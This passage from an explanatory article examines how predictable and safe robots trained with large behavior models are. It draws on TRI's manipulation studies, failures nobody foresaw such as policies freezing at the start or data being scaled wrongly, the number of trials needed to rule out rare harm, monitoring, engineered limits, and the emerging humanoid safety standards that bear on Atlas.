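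Success rates were generally low on the five difficult physical tasks. The longest, slicing an apple, takes up to three minutes and requires the arms to core, halve and slice the apple, wipe the knife and put it back in its sheath. Another, installing a brake rotor on a bicycle wheel, had 533 demonstrations. The fine-tuned model had a reliably higher success rate on two of the five tasks and got reliably further through the milestones on four. The researchers made the tests difficult, aiming for about 50 percent success, so that differences between policies would be easy to see. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how a policy would do at an easier job in a factory.

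### How much 50 attempts can establish

TRI warns in its summary of *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. If a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 rollouts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 36 to 64 percent, and if it succeeds in 10 of 20, from about 27 to 73 percent. Many published comparisons between robot policies depend on differences smaller than the width of such intervals.

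Even TRI's intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. The network starts from random settings and sees the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different policies. The intervals describe only the particular networks that TRI tested. To learn how well the method works on average, the researchers would have had to train many networks on the same data and test them all, which they considered too expensive.

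### Which training data help

In February 2026, Lin, Arora and colleagues at TRI and Tsinghua University followed up on the weakness in following language that the first study had found. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior* describes 89 policies built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. The researchers trained the policies with different mixtures of additional data and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 physical rollouts, again on Franka arms.

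Three kinds of additional training data helped policies cope better with distribution shift, new tasks and unfamiliar instructions: questions and answers about images, written descriptions of what robots or people were doing in recordings, and demonstrations from other types of robot. Converting robot movements into discrete codes, which some other laboratories favor, brought no reliable benefit. Without fine-tuning, a policy trained on all the useful data succeeded in 72.6 percent of simulated attempts at tasks missing from its training. Those tasks, such as putting an apple and a pear on a plate, used familiar objects and settings in new combinations, so they were much easier than slicing an apple.

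This means that the broad model's poor performance without fine-tuning in 2025 was at least partly due to its limited vision and language abilities, which better data can improve. Fine-tuning was still valuable for long tasks. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations of each of three new multi-step tasks, the best model completed an average of 90.2 percent of the steps.

Lin and colleagues found that none of the added data made a reliable difference on familiar tasks under normal conditions. This bears on TechTalks' explanation of the Atlas video, because operators had demonstrated the workshop job on Atlas itself. Data from other robots may well still help Atlas with an unfamiliar object or room. Demonstrations from other robots helped most early in training, before the policy specialized in the robot it would control. If that result holds for humanoids, it suggests using the Ramen data first,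 before the policy specializes in Atlas.

### What carries over to a walking robot

The Franka results on hand movements are the most applicable to Atlas. Like the Atlas policy, the Franka policies predict 1.6 seconds of motion at a time, carry out half of it and leave joint control to engineered software. If training on many tasks helps a pair of Franka arms grasp unfamiliar objects, it probably helps Atlas's arms at least somewhat.

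Unlike the table-mounted Franka arms in TRI's trials, Atlas takes steps. An arm that misses a kiwi can often try again from the same position. If Atlas puts a foot in the wrong place, its cameras move, its distance to every object changes, and its next reach starts from a posture that the operators may never have demonstrated. A bad enough step can end the attempt in a fall. The Franka arms also had cameras on their wrists and beside the table, while the Atlas policy uses only cameras in the head, where the robot's own arms can block the view. TRI's trials tested none of these conditions, so the figure of three to five times less data should not be applied to Atlas.

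TRI's strongest results came from models it had fine-tuned for a single task, and the Atlas policy may not have been fine-tuned this way. The Atlas video shows one policy doing three stages on request, and Boston Dynamics says it trained the policy on data from all the tasks together. The company calls some of that data "pretraining data", which may imply a later stage of specialization, but it does not describe one. If there was none, the closest match in the 2025 study is the broad model without fine-tuning, which did no better than a single-task policy. The match is imperfect because Boston Dynamics had collected many of its demonstrations on Atlas and kept adding more wherever the policy failed.

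Other teams have since produced some direct evidence from humanoids. *WB-WAM* (2026) tested a model with whole-body pretraining on five physical tasks, three of which required walking, with 20 trials per task. It reports a consistent advantage, which had also appeared in simulation. *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that its model, trained partly on recordings of people, succeeded in 25 of 40 physical trials (62.5 percent) across four tasks, 22.5 percentage points more than the best competing model. These results make it more likely that broad training also helps robots that walk. But the samples are small, and comparisons with another team's model do not isolate the effect of the training data, since the models may differ in other ways.

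TRI's testing method would transfer to Atlas more easily than its results would. The partners could compare a broadly trained policy with one trained only on the workshop job, running both from the same starting layouts in random order, with evaluators who don't know which policy is running. Fifty attempts with each would be enough to reveal a difference as large as the one TRI found with the kiwi.

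## Does a robot trained this way behave predictably?

A robot trained this way is only partly predictable. Engineers can limit how fast Atlas moves and how close it comes to people, whatever its network outputs. They cannot yet work out from the training data what a large behavior model will do in a particular situation, and in TRI's own trials the researchers saw several failures they had not expected. The limits help prevent collisions, but they do little to stop the robot from smoothly doing the wrong job. They are also harder to apply to a machine that can fall over when its power goes off.

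### Three meanings of "predictable"

A robot might be called predictable if engineers can trace its actions to a cause, if it acts similarly in similar conditions, or if it stays within safe bounds in new conditions. A robot can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an old industrial arm that replays a recorded path repeats its motion almost perfectly, but it will hit anyone standing in that path.

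Hand-engineered control clearly makes it easier to trace the cause of a failure. If a robot running MPC steps off the edge of a box, engineers can check where the software placed the edge and what the physics model predicted, and usually find the faulty part. They can also record every number inside Atlas's network, but nobody assigned those numbers a meaning. In the podcast interview *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (Automated, 2026), Tedrake said that roboticists had become "almost like behavioral scientists" who are "building things we don't fully understand" and must then probe them. He was fairly cheerful about this, because researchers can change a network's training data and measure its internal activity far more freely than biologists can with an animal.

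Given the same measurements, a model predictive control program normally computes the same plan. The Atlas network starts each action chunk from random noise, so it can produce different movements for the same scene, and a minute of work involves about 75 random draws. Engineers could reuse the same noise each time, but the camera images would still differ slightly. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* reports that TRI's simulator repeats exactly from a given random seed, but that the policies running in it are not guaranteed to. This variation is harmless if every version of the movement is safe, but it makes one good run weak evidence that the next will go well.

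Both kinds of control can fail in new conditions. MPC keeps the robot within the limits that engineers wrote, but only for the robot and room as the software represents them. If the perception software misses someone's arm, the robot can follow a plan that satisfies every limit and still hit the arm. If the physics model is wrong, the robot may fall. But engineers know many of the assumptions they made and can program the robot to stop when one fails, as the hydraulic Atlas did when an obstacle was too far from its place on the map. A network trained by behavior cloning has no such check unless someone adds one. It outputs a full chunk of actions for any image, including one unlike anything in its training.

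### The failures TRI did not expect

One of TRI's simulated tasks was to turn a cup upside down, for which operators had recorded ample data (490 demonstrations). The broadly trained model, after fine-tuning on this task, succeeded in 33.5 percent of 200 attempts, while the policy trained on the task alone succeeded in 68.5 percent. In 89 of the 200 attempts, the fine-tuned model never moved the robot from its starting pose. It succeeded in about 60 percent of the other 111, so this freezing accounts for most of the gap between the two. The freezing disappeared when the researchers changed conditions such as the lighting and textures.

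The researchers linked the freezing to idle frames at the start of some recordings, which occurred when the operator was slow to begin or the computer started recording before the teleoperation software had loaded. A robot trained by behavior cloning copies these pauses too. The researchers wrote a filter that deleted everything before the gripper had moved 5 centimeters or turned 15 degrees. It removed 11.7 percent of the simulated data and 3.3 percent of the data from TRI's physical arms.

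But the researchers had already applied this filter to the recordings used to fine-tune the cup model. The idle frames were in the broad training data, and 10,000 further training steps on clean recordings did not remove their effect. Someone who inspected only the 490 cup demonstrations would not have found the cause. The usual rule of thumb, that a policy does best in the conditions it was trained on, would also have misled them. A plausible explanation is that the altered scenes looked less like the idle frames, but the researchers did not establish this.

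Filtering idle frames out of the broad training data as well made the model start moving promptly, but it also began tasks nobody had requested more often. Fine-tuned models reliably beat the unfiltered broad model on 5 of 16 simulated tasks and the filtered one on 9. The researchers suspect that the idle frames had been teaching the network to use its instructions. Several tasks began from scenes that looked identical, so at that moment only the language prompt could distinguish them, and deleting the frames removed practice at using it. If that is right, the idle frames made the model slow to start but also less likely to start the wrong task, which would be very hard to guess from looking at them.

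A learned system can go wrong without anyone noticing, as the researchers learned when they found a coding error after their evaluations. The training software rescales most movement values so that the bulk of each data source's range falls between −1 and 1, but for some examples it used a different source's range. Suppose one robot's movements span 0 to 10 centimeters and another's span 0 to 40. A 5-centimeter movement by the first robot should become 0, but with the second robot's range it becomes −0.75. The first robot would convert −0.75 back into a movement of only 1.25 centimeters.

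A mistake like this in a hand-written controller would probably make a walking robot fall over at once. In TRI's models, correct examples diluted the bad ones, and the policies still worked. Fixing the error helped mainly under distribution shift, where the broad model then did reliably better on 4 of 16 tasks. So tests in familiar conditions could easily miss a fault that matters in unfamiliar ones.

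The training data allowed some useful forecasts. The researchers expected tasks with few demonstrations to go badly, and they did. Average performance also rose smoothly as the team added broad training data. But these are forecasts of average success, and a factory safety engineer also needs to know what the robot does when it fails.

Simulation did not reliably predict how the physical arms would behave. The freezing seen in simulation never occurred on them. On the kiwi task, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 9 percent of simulated attempts and 82 percent of physical ones. The simulator's stricter time limit explains some of the difference, but applying the same limit to the physical attempts lowered their success rate only to 70 percent. The simulated success rate was too low here, but on other tasks it could be too high.

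### How many trials would rule out a rare accident?

Suppose that a team makes 50 attempts at a task with Atlas, as many as TRI made in each of its physical tests, and nothing harmful happens. If the true chance of harm per attempt is *p*, the probability of 50 harmless attempts in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

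At 95 percent confidence, the data cannot rule out harmful events in about 5.8 percent of attempts, or one in 17. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 attempts without a harmful event (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956). At three minutes each, the length of TRI's longest task, those attempts would take 1,500 hours of robot time, not counting the time to reset the objects.

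A rate of one harmful event in 10,000 attempts may still be too high. If Hyundai deploys 25,000 Atlas robots, as it plans to, and each makes 500 attempts a day, there would be 1,250 harmful events a day. The robots might also share faults. When it announced the production model, Boston Dynamics (2026) advertised that once one Atlas learns a task, the whole fleet can immediately have it, and a flaw in the policy would spread the same way.

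The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, that test conditions match those in use, and that nobody changes the policy. The Atlas team violates the last assumption when it retrains its model after failures, because each retrained network is a new policy. Evidence about the old policy is still informative, but a sensible repair can introduce a different fault, as TRI's idle-frame filter did.

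### Can better training or monitoring solve this?

TRI's trials showed that broad training improves robustness, which Tedrake called "the magic of multitask pre-training." But while it made the models better on average, it also gave the cup policy a serious new fault, as that policy froze much more than the version without broad training.

Operators can also teach Atlas to recover from failures, as they did for dropped parts. This works well for failures the team has already seen or imagined. It helps less the first time a new failure occurs, and that first time matters most if the failure could injure someone.

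A person or program can monitor the robot for problems while it works. In TRI's physical trials, people watched the robot and ended an attempt if it behaved dangerously or got stuck. A simple timer would have caught the motionless arms. TRI researchers have also developed an automatic detector called FAIL-Detect, which is trained only on successful attempts. It reduces the policy's inputs and outputs to a running score, estimates how that score normally varies during a task, and raises an alarm when the score leaves the normal range. Because the detector needs no examples of failure, it could catch some failures that nobody foresaw. It might still miss a robot competently performing a familiar task that nobody requested, because the movement may look normal. Someone also has to decide what the robot should do after an alarm.

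### What engineered limits can and cannot do

The most reliable safeguards don't depend on understanding the network. A separate engineered layer can cap speed and force, keep the limbs from hitting each other, and slow the robot when a person approaches. TRI's tabletop arms had such a layer for collision avoidance. Such a layer's limits hold whatever the policy outputs, as long as its own sensors and software work.

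China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top walking speed of 0.5 meters per second near people, as Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) explains. At that speed, a robot using the Atlas policy's timing could travel 40 centimeters before its next action chunk took account of someone stepping in front of it, so a separate, faster safety system would have to stop it sooner.

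Limits on motion don't ensure that the robot does the task correctly, however. Atlas could put a part in the wrong bin, or set a heavy wheel down on a bench that isn't ready for it, without losing its balance or touching anyone. TRI saw a mild version of this on its physical arms. The broadly trained models sometimes did a different task before the requested one, and the operators could still count the attempt as a success. Such a mistake hardly matters when the robot is handling a kiwi, but on a car assembly line, a smooth and collision-free movement could leave a defect for someone else to discover.

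Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong. That is a good reason to want better policies, but it doesn't make collision avoidance any less valuable as a last safeguard.

Even stopping completely can be the wrong response to a fault. Tedrake told the podcast about a high school summer job writing control code for the paint shop at a Ford plant. He programmed the ventilation fans to switch off if something went wrong, such as someone tripping over a network cable, because that seemed safe. As he remembers it, the paint booth warmed from 81 to 82 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature at which union rules let workers leave, and they walked off the line. The code was entirely hand-written and easy to trace, but Tedrake had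 misjudged what was safe in that building.

### Stopping a robot that balances

A fixed industrial arm with brakes on its joints usually stays in place when its power is cut. A legged robot may collapse, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect, and Atlas can be carrying up to 50 kilograms if it falls. Atlas needs power and working balance software to stop safely.

Agility Robotics, a competitor of Boston Dynamics, has designed its Digit 5 humanoid to stop or sit down when it detects a person nearby. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) says that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than wheeled ones. Sitting is a sensible response, but it is a controlled movement, so it doesn't help if the controller has failed.

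Tedrake avoided the problem at Walden by choosing wheels. The Next Web reported that wheeled robots slow down and stop around people more easily and can meet existing factory safety rules. Tedrake said of legged robots that people on the factory floor "aren't ready, and they don't want them yet." He has a company to promote, but the physical argument is sound because a robot on a wide enough wheeled base stays upright without power. However, it cannot step over things or change its stance to reach into a low bin, as Atlas did in the workshop. Wheels also don't stop a policy from choosing the wrong task, and Walden's robots run on large behavior models too.

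Manufacturers already have safety standards for wheeled machines but nothing as mature for walking ones, according to i-SCOOP. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. It will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power." According to the proposal for the standard, ISO's rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude these robots, and its rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around.

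Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work on the new standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, which would put publication in about mid-2028. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft under consultation, and ISO does not appear to have announced a later stage since. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover its integration into particular applications. Many questions about a learned task would fall under Part 2, because whether a movement is dangerous can depend on the workplace.

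Testers also lack agreed methods. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* describes an 18-month study in which a group at the engineering association IEEE called for new tests of humanoids' stability and of how they fall. China's new standards do set numerical targets, including a success rate of at least 90 percent for grasping rigid objects with one arm. But a robot could meet that target and still fail one grasp in ten, and the target doesn't distinguish between a harmless miss and a part dropped on someone's foot.

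Another draft standard, from ISO, is more relevant to the trouble TRI had. It covers the datasets that developers use to train humanoids, includes requirements for data quality, and reached the committee stage on 30 June 2026. It might have prompted an earlier check for idle frames and incorrectly scaled data, but TRI couldn't have learned from it that deleting the idle frames would make the broad model worse at following instructions.

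### Atlas's factory training

Hyundai opened a training center for Atlas at its car plant in Georgia in September 2026. The center is laid out much like a production line, with car bodies, part shelves and workbenches, and Atlas has to learn jobs there and show that it can do them before moving to the real line. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes footage of the robots lifting wheels and sharing a workspace while researchers stand right beside them watching monitors. The footage, from a documentary that Hyundai co-produced, shows that the researchers are willing to stand that close, but not how often they have to intervene. It is unclear whether these robots use any model from the TRI partnership.

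In its announcement, Boston Dynamics lists "human detection and fenceless guarding" among the production robot's safety features. Fenceless guarding generally means protecting people with sensors instead of a physical fence. The company does not explain in the announcement how Atlas responds when it detects someone, or how it stops while carrying a load. People can also control the robot by teleoperation or from a tablet, so they could take over after an alarm if there were time.

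The Georgia center could supply much of the missing evidence. Ten robots each making one attempt a minute would complete 30,000 attempts in 50 hours. That would be a meaningful safety test for a policy that engineers then left unchanged and used in a workplace much like the test area. Neither Hyundai nor Boston Dynamics appears to have published such results.
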